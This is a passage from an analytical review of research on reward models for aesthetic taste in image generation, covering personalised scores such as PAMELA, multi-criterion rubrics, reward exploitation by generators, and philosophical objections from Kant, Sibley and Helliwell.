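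Some of this shift may come from the generators, because the team had searched for unusual starting noise and almost any change might have moved the picture back towards the generator's typical doctor. But that doesn't easily explain the large differences between scores, or why images of non-white people mostly stayed non-white when the team lowered the scores instead. In a separate test on sets of closely matched AI-generated images, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest". Scores for pictures of people at work also tended to follow the real share of women in each occupation. These scores therefore seem to reflect what is common in their data as well as people's preferences.

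Taylor and colleagues cite the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argues in *Distinction* (1984 in English) that people's taste follows their class and education and helps them mark their social position. On this account, raters who share a background will agree whether or not they have found a standard, so a high rate of agreement may only mean that a company recruited similar people. The genetic study of taste offers some support, because how typical someone's taste in abstract images was appeared to depend on environment alone, including the environment that family members share.

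Bourdieu's work also offers an argument against personal scores, though. If taste follows social position, a score for each social group might do nearly as well as a score for each person, and would be much easier to learn.

Supporters of a shared score can respond to both audits by recruiting a wider range of raters and training again. Neither audit shows that this would fail. A personal score may also inherit the faults of a shared one. Bai and colleagues trained the part of their personal scores common to all users on the same public votes used to train PickScore. They also warn that personalised generation may reinforce a user's biases.

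### PAMELA, a score fitted to each rater

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a dataset in which many identifiable people rated the same images. It contains roughly 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, with about 15 raters per image. The roughly 200 participants rated an average of 365 images each. The images include paintings, fashion, product photographs and food.

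Raters saw one image at a time and moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent". They were instructed to consider, in a single rating, how beautiful the image was and how much they liked it, preferred it and felt drawn to it. This combines two things Kant kept apart, mere liking and the judgement of taste, so a rater who found an image beautiful but didn't care for it couldn't record both.

The PAMELA predictor is a network that combines the image, the prompt, a description of the image, the rater's demographic details and a user embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers that training adjusts for each person so it can represent their particular taste. The predictor still returns a scalar score.

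A new user has no embedding, so Maerten and colleagues estimate one from a few ratings. They first compute a profile p from the images she has rated:

p = Σ rᵢvᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers that an image network produces for image i, and rᵢ is her rating of it, so images she rates highly count for more. They then find the five people in the training data whose profiles are most similar to hers and blend those people's embeddings. Each person's weight is proportional to exp(s / 0.1), where s is the similarity between that person's profile and hers, so someone whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

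This is quick, but it can only describe a new user as a mixture of existing users. It also makes her profile depend on which images she rated, so two people with identical taste would get different profiles if they rated different images.

The main test used 27 new users and 914 new images. With 15 sample ratings per person, the predictor chose the image that the user had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs. HPSv3, a shared score, managed 64.3%, and the LAION predictor managed 51.1%, barely better than guessing. Two points is a small lead, and it depends on the number of sample ratings:

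| Sample ratings from the new user | PAMELA accuracy (%) | HPSv3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| 20 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| 25 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

More ratings should help, or at least do no harm, so the peak at 15 ratings looks partly like luck. Maerten and colleagues compared these settings on the test data and reported the best one as their main result, which tends to overstate accuracy. With five or ten ratings, about as many as an impatient user might give, the personal score did slightly worse than HPSv3.

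The comparison also gives PAMELA an advantage unrelated to personal taste. Maerten and colleagues trained their predictor on ratings from the same project, and images from the same two generators, as those in the comparison, but they used HPSv3 and the other models without retraining them. A shared score trained on the same data might have matched or beaten the personal one.

The paper's ablation, a test that removes one part of the system at a time, is more informative. Its results are averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets, of artworks and photographs, also used in training. Removing the user's identity embedding but keeping her demographic details lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 71.2% for people in the training data, but raised it from 70.6% to 71.9% for new people. So the embedding improved accuracy when the system had learned it directly from a person's many ratings, and reduced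 it when the system had to estimate it from 15.

Leaving out demographic details lowered accuracy for new people only from 70.6% to 70.3%, which weakens the case for a score for each social group. The details included age, gender, education and experience with art, but class in Bourdieu's sense involves more than that. Maerten and colleagues did see a pattern with age, as pictures they tuned for younger groups came out more saturated.

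The best evidence that the predictor learned individual taste comes from pairs on which users disagreed. A shared score ranks each pair the same way for everyone, so it can't beat 50% on evenly split pairs, however good its training data. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in the training data and 55.2% for new people. A better general measure of quality couldn't produce either gain. But 55.2% is not far above chance, and with only 27 new users the uncertainty is larger than the 13,000 comparisons suggest.

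Many of PAMELA's errors involved pairs of images that a user had rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues excluded these pairs, its accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, and PAMELA's lead over it grew only slightly, so excluding near-ties doesn't show that a personal score is much better than a shared one.

Maerten and colleagues then used the predictor to make pictures. For each of 18 prompts, a language model proposed 20 rewordings at a time, a generator drew them, and the reworded prompt whose picture scored highest went into the next round, for up to five rounds. They did this for six people from the training data, and also with HPSv3 and with Q-Align, another shared score. People then chose between pairs of the resulting pictures without knowing how each had come about. The team used the Bradley–Terry model to turn 7,650 comparisons into scores on the Elo scale,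 which is best known from chess:

| Picture | Elo score |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person viewing it | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for someone else | 1038 |
| No optimisation | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align | 922 |

Pictures optimised for the viewer led the unoptimised ones by 49 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that she would choose them 57% of the time. Pictures optimised for somebody else led by 22 points. The remaining 27 points are the personal part, and mean that she would choose a picture optimised for her over one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time. People evidently liked some of the same improvements, so these results support a shared component of taste as well as an individual one.

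Six people is a very small sample, and the system had learned embeddings for all six from their many ratings. The study also didn't include pictures optimised with the same predictor after removing all information about the user. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a good shared version of PAMELA would have come close to 1065. The poor results for HPSv3 and Q-Align don't answer this, because those models were trained differently and optimising for them made the pictures worse.

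### Weights fitted to past choices

Bai and colleagues give stronger evidence for personal scores, in the form of their eight-point gain over shared weights. Their method resembles the psychologists' division of taste. They write a user's weights as

λ = G + b

where G is a set of weights for everybody and b is the user's own departure from it. Training penalises large values of b, so a user with few recorded choices stays close to the common taste, and one with many can move further away. This suits a creative tool well, because a new user gets a reasonable shared score at first and a more personal one as she makes choices.

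Bai and colleagues found the 50 visual dimensions that the weights apply to by having a vision-language model check 50,000 images for 512 attributes, such as art style, mood and colour palette, and training a network to compress the results. They tested the method on 631 real users of the web app behind Pick-a-Pic, holding out 50 of each user's choices. The versions with personal and shared weights used the same data and the same kind of network, so comparing them is fair, unlike comparing PAMELA with HPSv3.

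The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 choices. That seems to conflict with PAMELA, where 15 ratings from a new person did more harm than good. One likely reason for the difference is that all 631 users in the study by Bai and colleagues took part in training, which alternated between fitting people's weights and improving the shared dimensions. Bai and colleagues did not test how well the dimensions work for people who join after training, as every customer of a finished tool would.

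The web app may also have made its users' choices easier to predict, because each winning image stayed on screen for the next comparison. Bai and colleagues describe holding out pairs of images, not whole prompts, so an image in a test pair could also have appeared in a training pair for the same user. A system trained on a user's choice of an image has a good chance of predicting that the user will choose it again, even if it has learned little about their taste. Users also wrote their own prompts, so some of the gain could come from learning which subjects each person likes. The size of these effects is unknown, but holding out all the choices for a prompt would be an easy check.

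Two of the other results involve no human judgements of the method. One is a preliminary test in which Bai and colleagues invented five users whose preferences were weighted sums of five existing scores. The method predicted about 90% of these users' choices, while the best single score predicted about 80%. This shows that the method can recover preferences of the form it assumes, but real people's preferences may not have that form.

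The image generation test used the personal scores of the 631 real users to adjust the starting noise, and the adjusted images beat the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. But the language model GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons, using a profile of each user that it had written after seeing ten of their choices. It was also instructed to ignore image quality. The 63.0% therefore measures agreement with a model's description of each user's taste, and the users themselves might have chosen differently.

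### What would settle how much of taste is shared

The most useful missing data are repeated judgements by the same people. PAMELA's ratings for an image come from about 15 different people, so they can't show which disagreements would persist if those people rated it again. If the same people compared the same pictures again a few weeks later, researchers could measure how consistent each person's choices are. That consistency would limit how accurate any personal score could be, just as agreement between people limits the accuracy of a shared one.

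By the same arithmetic as before, if people repeat 80% of their choices and are equally unsure about every pair, a perfect personal score would predict 89% of their choices. If they are certain about some pairs and choose at random between the rest, it would predict only 80%. In that second case, the 77% that Bai and colleagues report would be close to the best possible result, and a better model of taste could add little.

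Everyone should judge the same pictures, which should come from one generator and one prompt at a time, as they do when the designer uses her tool. Researchers could then divide the variation in their judgments into shared taste, private taste and noise for the kind of choice these tools offer. A panel of experienced designers, given plenty of time, would also test Hume's idea that practice removes much of the disagreement. If the designers agreed far more than casual raters do, the case for a good shared score would be stronger. If they were just as divided as casual raters but each gave the same answers when asked again, recruiting more designers would not produce a single standard for them.

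Developers also need to know how much of each person's private taste a tool can learn. They could train two versions of a model on the same dataset, one with user identities and one without, and have both make pictures for people who aren't in the dataset. Those people would choose between the pictures after giving the tool five, ten and fifty ratings. If they preferred the personalized version's pictures only after fifty ratings, most users would do better with a shared score, at least for their first few sessions.

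## The view that taste needs several criteria

A tool using a good personal score could rank the designer's fourth poster first, but neither she nor the developer could tell from the number why it won. People who want several criteria would score a poster separately for qualities such as legibility, composition and originality. They think a single number hides trade-offs, since a 7 could belong to a legible but dull poster or to a striking one with a misspelt name. When the number is wrong, a developer can't see which part of the judgement failed. Training can also raise the score in the easiest way, perhaps by making every picture glossier, while something else people care about gets worse.

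The view that taste needs several criteria conflicts only mildly with a scalar objective. A tool that shows one poster first has to rank the posters, and most people who build multi-criterion systems do so by adding the separate scores into one number.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The best-known argument about scalar rewards concerns intelligence in general rather than taste. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities that make up an agent's intelligence could arise from maximising a single reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Their main example from computing is AlphaZero, a program from their own laboratory, DeepMind, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had set separate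 objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all of these together, along with trade-offs that nobody had formalised well, such as the one between influence and territory.

By analogy, a generator trained on one aesthetic score could learn about legibility and colour by itself, wherever they affected the score. Silver and colleagues say that human feedback can define even a goal as vague as "I'll know it when I see it", and that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, which a general method for maximising reward would also solve.

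The analogy with Go is imperfect because winning is exactly what a Go player wants, while an aesthetic score only estimates what people want. A Go program that wins more has therefore struck a better balance, but a generator that raises its aesthetic score may have struck a worse one.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward can produce some kinds of intelligence but reject the assumption that the reward should be one number. They would use a vector, a list with one number for each objective. They also argue that vector methods are more general than scalar ones. A scalar is a vector with a single entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, but not the other way round.

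Part of the case for several criteria comes from biology. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and the relative value of these goals keeps changing. A hungry animal, for example, values food more than a full one does. But a scalar that depended on the animal's state could follow these changes, so this is a better argument against fixed weights than against scalars.

The practical arguments for several criteria apply more directly to posters. If a tool has learned legibility and originality separately, and the client now wants a poster that people can read from across the street, the designer only has to change the weights. A tool that has learned one overall score needs new comparisons. Separate objectives also let a developer trace a bad result to the trade-off that caused it.

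Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities, such as comparing posters on looks only when they are equally legible. This problem arises only when the higher priority can vary by small degrees, because a large enough bonus can enforce a yes/no requirement such as correct spelling.

Their agent still needs a utility function, which calculates how much an outcome is worth from its scores on every objective. The agent therefore ends up ranking outcomes when it chooses between them. The advantage is that the separate scores stay visible until then, and the utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

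### A design that no weighting selects

Suppose a tool scores three designs from 0 to 10 on clarity and surprise.

| Design | Clarity | Surprise | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If clarity has weight w and surprise has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the totals are

A = 10w, B = 10(1 − w), C = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 5 and C never wins. But neither A nor B beats C on both criteria, and a designer could sensibly prefer C because A is dull and B is unreadable. Collecting more of her choices would not help, since no weights would put C first.

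Vamplew and colleagues point out that all weighted sums have this limit. On a graph of clarity against surprise, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum never selects a design below that line. A balanced design that scored 6 on both criteria would lie above the line and would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the tool instead scores each design by the lower of its two marks, C gets 4 and A and B get 0. Each design still has a single score, so the problem is the linear weighting rather than the use of a single number. Adding the square roots of the marks also ranks C first, with 4 against about 3.2 each for A and B. Neither rule is right for everyone. The lower-mark rule would rank C above a design with 10 for clarity and 3 for surprise, which many people would find perverse, and it assumes that a 4 for clarity is as bad as a 4 for surprise.

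### Fixed criteria with learned weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, whose first author also led the work on ImageReward, divide the judgement of an image into 61 yes/no questions. These cover alignment with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. Trained annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images, and the team used the answers to train a vision-language model to do the same. If xᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score is

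R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

The team used logistic regression to fit the weights to 44,000 human comparisons. In this case, that is the Bradley–Terry formula with the weighted sum as each picture's score. Anyone can look up how much each answer contributed to a picture's total.

A sum of yes/no answers can select C because many of the questions are about successive degrees of the same quality. Suppose a yes to "Is clarity at least 4?" adds 3 points, a yes to "Is clarity 10?" adds 1 more, and two similar questions score surprise the same way. C then scores 6, while A and B score 4 each. But the sum can't treat surprise as a merit in a legible poster and a fault in an illegible one unless someone adds a question about the combination.

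VisionReward lost little accuracy on images by splitting up the judgement, but it didn't clearly gain any. On the HPDv2 comparisons, it reached 81.7%, against 83.3% for HPSv2. On 500 new pairs from a single generator, it predicted 59.5% of choices, against 57.6% for PickScore and 55.6% for HPSv2, but a two-point lead over PickScore means little in a test that small. On six-second videos, it led HPSv2 by much more, 72.1% to 62.5%, but HPSv2 was built to judge still images.

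When Xu and colleagues tune a generator with DPO, they use a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. On a video generator, ordinary DPO lowered the score for following the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697, while this stricter rule raised it to 1.766. The scores came from VisionReward, not viewers, so they show that the rule protects each measured dimension but not that people like the videos better. The rule would also discard every pair among A, B and C, so a generator could not learn from them how to balance clarity against surprise.

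Fixed weights work poorly when pictures have different purposes. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PortraitAes*, observe that the same blur may weaken an identity portrait but support an artistic one. Their model assigns each portrait to one of nine photographic intents, each with its own weights for six dimensions such as composition, tone and emotion. The resulting weighted average is a scalar that depends on the picture's purpose. Experts also wrote veto and cap rules so that good marks on other dimensions could not offset a serious failure. These rules partly serve the same purpose as the lower-mark rule for C.

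The model's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with the reference scores on the main test. But a language model had produced the reference scores by following the experts' rubric, with experts checking the results. The correlation therefore measures how well the new model learned the rubric, not whether people who look at portraits would agree with its scores.

### Rubrics written by language models

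One list of criteria may suit portraits but not every prompt. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that can read images as well as text, to write a new rubric for each prompt. The model proposes criteria several times, with the aspects to consider listed in a different order each time, then picks the ten most important. It then gives each generated image a 1 for every criterion the image fully meets and a 0 for the rest. The reward is the average of the ten marks.

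Feng and colleagues describe the weighting as adapting to the prompt, but their formula weights all ten criteria equally, so only the choice of criteria adapts. If the spelling of the jazz festival's name were one of the ten, an image that got it wrong would lose a tenth of the marks, the same as for a small error in the background.

The team tuned several generators with this reward and with others for comparison. The main test was GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the generators. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its text.

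| Generator | Before tuning | Tuned on HPSv2 | Tuned on CLIPScore | Tuned on RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 81.2 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

RubricRL also beat the four other rewards in the comparison. Tuning on HPSv2 made two of the generators worse at following prompts, which supports the complaint that raising one score can damage a quality that the score barely measures. But the test favours rubrics, because a checklist can easily cover counts and colours. People shown pictures for 100 prompts chose RubricRL's most often, but perhaps because those pictures followed the prompts better.

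Rubric scores also depend on the model that assigns them. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's marks in 94.8% of cases, but the model sometimes miscounted overlapping objects such as zebras. A fourth, much smaller generator, whose pictures were often poor, scored slightly lower on counting after training.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn both the criteria and their weights from people's choices, and their method needs only 256 comparisons. It works in rounds:

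1. A language model sees a prompt, two images and the human choice. It explains what might justify the choice and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. A second model judges every image against every rule. Its mark is the probability it gives to the answer "yes".
3. A logistic regression fits a weight to each rule, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes those of redundant rules to zero. The team keeps the rules with the largest positive weights.
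4. The language model examines pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly and proposes new rules for the next round.

The final score is the weighted sum of the marks. The team can read every rule, which is an improvement on HPSv3. But the language model is given the human choice before it explains it, so a rule may predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

On MMRB2, a set of human preferences from outside the training data, the rubric reached 62.5% accuracy with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge. HPSv3 reached 59.4%, as did the same small model when it compared the two images without a rubric. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the best rubric reached 71.4% and direct comparison 70.8%. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the judge, and the criteria helped the weak judge more than the strong one. On HPSv3's own test data, HPSv3 reached 74.0%, well ahead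 of the rubric with either the small judge (63.9%) or Gemini (70.0%). A developer with over a million suitable comparisons would still predict choices better by learning the score directly.

Kao and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a single learned score is easier to exploit than a rubric. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward and tried a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The version tuned on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, yet its image still scored high on HPSv3. The version tuned on the rubric showed only the hat and the snowball.

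One picture is weak evidence, but the team also asked 30 people to choose among four versions of the generator on 20 prompts. They picked the version trained on the rubric 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These results suggest that the rubric was harder to exploit than the scalar rewards at this amount of training. However, training on the rubric still maximises one weighted sum, and a generator could learn to satisfy the judge on every rule without making a better picture.

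### Three kinds of creativity

In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) give an object separate creativity scores for its geometry, material and texture, three properties taken from how computer graphics builds an image. The same network gives a fourth score for overall creativity, which it learns from separate judgements instead of calculating it from the other three.

Five people with design training compared images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases on all four scores. Han and colleagues trained CREward on the judgements of a language model, Gemma 3, then checked it against those five people's judgements. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings. Surprise is an older measure that gives one score for all kinds of creativity.

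| Kind of creativity | Between designers | CREward with the designers' average | Surprise with the designers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

CREward's 0.76 for texture doesn't show that it judges better than a designer, because an average of five rankings is steadier, and so easier to match, than any single ranking. CREward beat Surprise by a clear margin on each kind of creativity, but by much less on overall creativity, where both give a single number.

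The designers' overall creativity rankings correlated more strongly with their geometry rankings (0.84) than with their texture rankings (0.58). A tool that maximised overall creativity would therefore mostly produce unusual shapes, which is little use to someone designing a handbag in a fixed shape. Han and colleagues used the separate scores to build sliders that each strengthen one kind of creativity, although a slider sometimes slightly affected the other kinds. Creativity is also only one part of taste, since a highly inventive chair can still be ugly.

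### When detailed feedback helps

None of this shows that developers should ask people for more detailed judgements. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea on about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated how satisfied they would be with each image for a particular use (a phone background, T-shirt or slide). One reward model learned the average rating directly. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, was captivating or matched the verbs in its prompt, then combined them in a weighted sum.

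The direct model predicted new ratings better and needed only one label per image. In a second test, people compared images that the direct model favoured with images that the twelve-attribute model favoured. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. People were also unsure about many of the individual attributes. Judging all eight attributes of image quality took about 186 seconds, compared with 53 for an overall preference.

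The attribute models may have lost for reasons unrelated to the value of detail. Their attribute labels came from AI models and may not match how people judge distortion or charm. Averaging the ratings over three uses may also have blurred the differences in preference between uses that Xie and colleagues' nine intents are meant to preserve.

Collins and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they defined a "good" image themselves, using a few rules about whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes beat one that learned only the overall judgment. Adding other attributes made little difference, but a model that learned only those other attributes did far worse than the one that learned the overall judgment.

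Detailed feedback can help a great deal if the developer lists the right criteria, but it can do harm if the list omits them. A directly learned score might still pick up a quality that nobody thought to list.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

Most rubrics for posters would count the crowded lettering on the designer's fourth poster as a fault, although it may be part of what makes the poster good. The philosopher Frank Sibley held that no list of ordinary features can guarantee that an aesthetic term such as "graceful" applies. The designer's third poster, for example, met her whole brief but was dull.

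The way these systems use their criteria makes the problem worse. Kao and colleagues keep only rules with positive weights, because a rubric is hard to interpret if meeting a rule can lower the score. This also improved accuracy slightly. But a feature that raises the score then does so in every picture. A longer list could include exceptions, such as allowing crowded lettering if the rest of the poster is nearly empty, though someone would have to anticipate them.

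Defenders of listed criteria can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete, because people can read it and change it. Feng and colleagues let users change what a rubric covers by editing the instructions to the model that writes it. Vamplew and colleagues propose regularly reviewing the results, then adjusting the priorities or adding a missing objective. The designer could delete a rule about even spacing and add one against sunsets. To make similar changes to PickScore, the developer would have to collect more comparisons and retrain it.

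This is a good reply when she can say what is wrong, as with the misspelt name or the saxophonist, but a weaker one when she recognises a quality and can't describe it. She would also be editing the rubric only after seeing the poster that prompted the change. If she added "lettering crowded into a corner" because it worked once, the tool would reward it in the next ten posters whether or not it suited them. In Feng and colleagues' user studies, people chose between finished pictures. The studies did not test whether editing a rubric brings a designer closer to a poster she would accept.

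## The view that taste should not be a training target

The designer can edit a rubric, but the tool still maximises whatever she leaves in it. Some critics object to the maximising itself, and they tend to combine two claims. One is that nobody can specify taste, so a score always measures something else. The other is that developers shouldn't optimise for taste even if they can specify it, because art would become duller or people would stop judging for themselves. A critic could hold either claim alone, for example by believing that a score ranks posters exactly as the designer would but still not wanting a generator to maximise it.

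### Kant and Sibley on rules

The claim that nobody can specify taste goes back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). For Kant, a judgement of taste rests on a feeling yet claims everyone's agreement, conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls subjectivity and universality. The judgement doesn't rest on a concept, so nobody can prove that something is beautiful the way they can prove that a figure is square, by measuring it against a definition. Kant thinks that a hundred people praising a poem cannot make a listener find it beautiful, and neither can a critic who cites all the established rules.

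Kant also distinguishes judging one rose from generalising about roses. Someone who looks at a rose and calls it beautiful makes a judgement of taste. Someone who concludes from many such judgements that roses are beautiful makes what he calls a logical judgement. A reward model's score resembles the generalisation, because the model calculates it from many people's past choices. On Kant's account, then, the score can summarise judgements of taste but is not itself one. It can still be useful, as the generalisation about roses is to someone ordering flowers by telephone.

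*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) examines the missing rules in more detail by comparing words such as "delicate" and "balanced" with words such as "intelligent". Nobody can define "intelligent" exactly, but being good at chess always counts towards it, and someone with enough abilities of that kind is undeniably intelligent. No colour or shape always counts towards "delicate", and no combination of them guarantees it. A vase can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled without being delicate. Pale colours and slim lines are just as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. Regular metre can strengthen one poem and make another monotonous, and a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

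Sibley does allow rules that exclude a quality. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. He also limits his argument to words that describe a work's character. He suspects that "good" has no conditions either, but he treats that as a separate question and doesn't argue for it. His argument therefore applies directly to judging whether a poster is balanced, but only indirectly to judging whether it is better than another poster.

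### What a learned model can do without rules

This should discourage anyone who hopes to write a formula for delicacy. But a reward model such as HPSv3 doesn't require one, because it learned from examples, which is how Sibley thinks people learn aesthetic words too.

Sibley would object that people can't extract principles from the examples, no matter how complex the principles are or how many examples they have. But he also holds that a picture's delicacy depends on its exact combination of colours and shapes. If so, two identical pictures are equally delicate, and some function from pixels to delicacy exists. People may never be able to state that function as a list of conditions, but a network doesn't need such a list to approximate it.

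Sometimes even the exact pixels aren't enough to judge an image. *Made by and for humans?* (Arielli, 2024) mentions Sherrie Levine's *After Walker Evans* (1981), which might look physically identical to the photographs Walker Evans took in 1936. The two are different artworks that express different ideas, but a score based only on the image must rate them the same. A score conditioned on who made the picture and when could rate them differently, so the example is a problem for scores that use too little information, but not for scalar scores in general.

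Sibley anticipated something like a reward model. He imagines a man with no aesthetic sensitivity who hides this by generalising from what other people say. The man would often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object could make his calculations wrong. Even when he was right, he would have "not seen, but guessed" that the object was delicate.

Developers can test the complaint about reliability. PickScore predicted people's preferences about as well as Kirstain and colleagues' human testers did, at least on ordinary images. The complaint about guessing would stand at any level of accuracy, because predicting people's choices is not the same as making them.

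If the tool ranks first the poster a designer would have chosen, it often makes little difference to her whether it judged the posters or only predicted how people would judge them. The difference matters more when she disagrees and wants a reason. Sibley describes how critics persuade people by pointing to features of a work until they see it as the critic does. A colleague can point out how the crowded corner sets off the empty space, but a score of 7 doesn't identify any feature of the poster. A tool that predicts verdicts also depends on people continuing to judge, since without their verdicts it has nothing to predict.

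The literary scholar Leif Weatherby thinks the line between human taste and machine output is less clear than this. Celine Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, reports his view that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, through the criticism they learn from and the ratings people give their answers. He attributes the idea that taste is the last uniquely human ability to anxiety among industry leaders whose other skills are losing value. His point shows that models learn from judgements of taste, but it doesn't establish whether their output is a judgement or a prediction of one.

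### Judging at first hand

A related argument is that people must experience a work for themselves before they can judge it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this the acquaintance principle. He thought that judgements of aesthetic value can't pass from one person to another, with narrow exceptions. Someone who has read glowing reviews of a film but hasn't seen it can say that it is supposed to be wonderful, but would overstep by saying that it is. Sibley similarly observes that even if someone explains exactly why an unseen vase is graceful, the listener can always wonder whether it really is.

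A reward model receives the whole image, so it has more information about the work than the reader of a review. But acquaintance with a work means experiencing it, and Helliwell, a philosopher who works on AI art, says in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Alice Helliwell* that today's systems probably don't experience anything. She adds that such systems might still make things that people find aesthetically valuable.

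The principle restricts who can claim to have judged a work, and a developer can respect it by calling the score a prediction. People often rely on such predictions to choose films and restaurants. The designer satisfies the principle when she looks at all four of her posters before accepting one. The principle matters more when a tool makes a hundred posters and shows her only the four with the highest scores, because the other 96 are rejected on the prediction alone.

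### The case for some misalignment

None of these arguments shows that maximising a good prediction would be harmful. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, comes closer. She starts from the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems share human values. Researchers usually mean moral values, but their framing also covers aesthetic values. Helliwell argues that people should not want full alignment in aesthetics. This supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate position that AI systems should share some human values without following every human preference.

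She argues in part that people are often poor judges of what would be good for them. A system that always gave them the pictures they think they want would never give them anything like a Van Gogh. She also cites evidence that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the reverse, and she suspects that such differences could lead to qualities that nobody values yet.

Her best example is the weirdness of AI images with extra fingers and misplaced features, failures that a human artist wouldn't produce and that some artists sought out. In the forthcoming paper *The Aesthetics of AI Art*, Helliwell places weirdness at the centre of how we should think about such work. Vlaad (2026) argues in a thesis that artists can exploit a system's biases through their prompts, and that the results have an aesthetic feature Vlaad calls misalignment.

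However, most pictures with six-fingered hands are just faulty, and Helliwell acknowledges that misalignment can be worthless or harmful. One of her hypothetical systems has a different threshold for boredom and keeps making almost the same image. Another learns that people enjoy dining in the dark and permanently damages their sight to enrich the experience. Her argument supports leaving room for some departures from human taste, but it gives developers no way to tell in advance which ones are worth having.

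The podcast's hosts object that people may already have valued beauty and complexity in 1913, and that Stravinsky may have shown them a new way to achieve both. A system fully aligned with those deeper values could then have written his music. Helliwell replies that a system has to infer values from people's preferences and behaviour, so it can't learn values that people have not yet shown. She would concede if someone solved that problem. Her argument therefore gives developers a reason not to fit a generator too closely to present choices, but it would not apply to a score that somehow tracked what people would come to value.

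Arielli raises a more ordinary worry about kitsch. Most people would rate a sunset above a rubbish bin, so a system that learns average preferences will make many sunsets. He points out that taste also includes a sense of what is in bad taste, and that this sense varies with class and social setting, so a sunset that one person finds beautiful can be a cliché to another. Like Hume, he warns that pictures that are easy to like can soon become dull. Users of a generator start from its stock of idyllic landscapes and magazine-cover faces, and need what Arielli calls "escape velocity" to get away from it. The designer's saxophonist is a fair example.

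A personal score would help with the sunset, but Arielli thinks people who see only what suits them could end up in aesthetic echo chambers, with little art in common. He doesn't conclude that developers should give up on alignment. A system aligned with average taste would write songs with verses and choruses, while one not aligned with it might produce music as difficult as Schoenberg's twelve-tone works, which appeal to a small, well-trained audience. Arielli suggests letting listeners adjust the complexity or giving them opportunities to learn to enjoy harder music. A score can easily provide the adjustable setting, but not the opportunities to learn.

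### Value capture and the activity of judging

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with how scores affect the people who use them. He uses the term value capture for cases in which someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then dominates their decisions. For instance, a woman buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and finds that she now cares mainly about her step count.

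Value capture could also happen to a team building an image tool, which might start out wanting good pictures and end up wanting a higher HPSv3 score. In over-optimisation, people like the pictures less as the score rises, but in value capture their own standards move towards the score, so they may never complain. This makes value capture hard to detect. It also makes the criticism hard to prove, because a critic has to show that the old standards were better and not just different.

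Capture happens only if someone adopts the number as a goal. The designer never sees the tool's internal score, so the developer runs the greater risk. Developers can resist it, as LAION did when it chose its predictor by eye rather than by the closest fit to the ratings. Artists can be captured too. Arielli notes that musicians already write tracks to suit streaming platforms. But he also suggests that a machine judge might free people to experiment, because they don't fear its disapproval the way they fear another person's.

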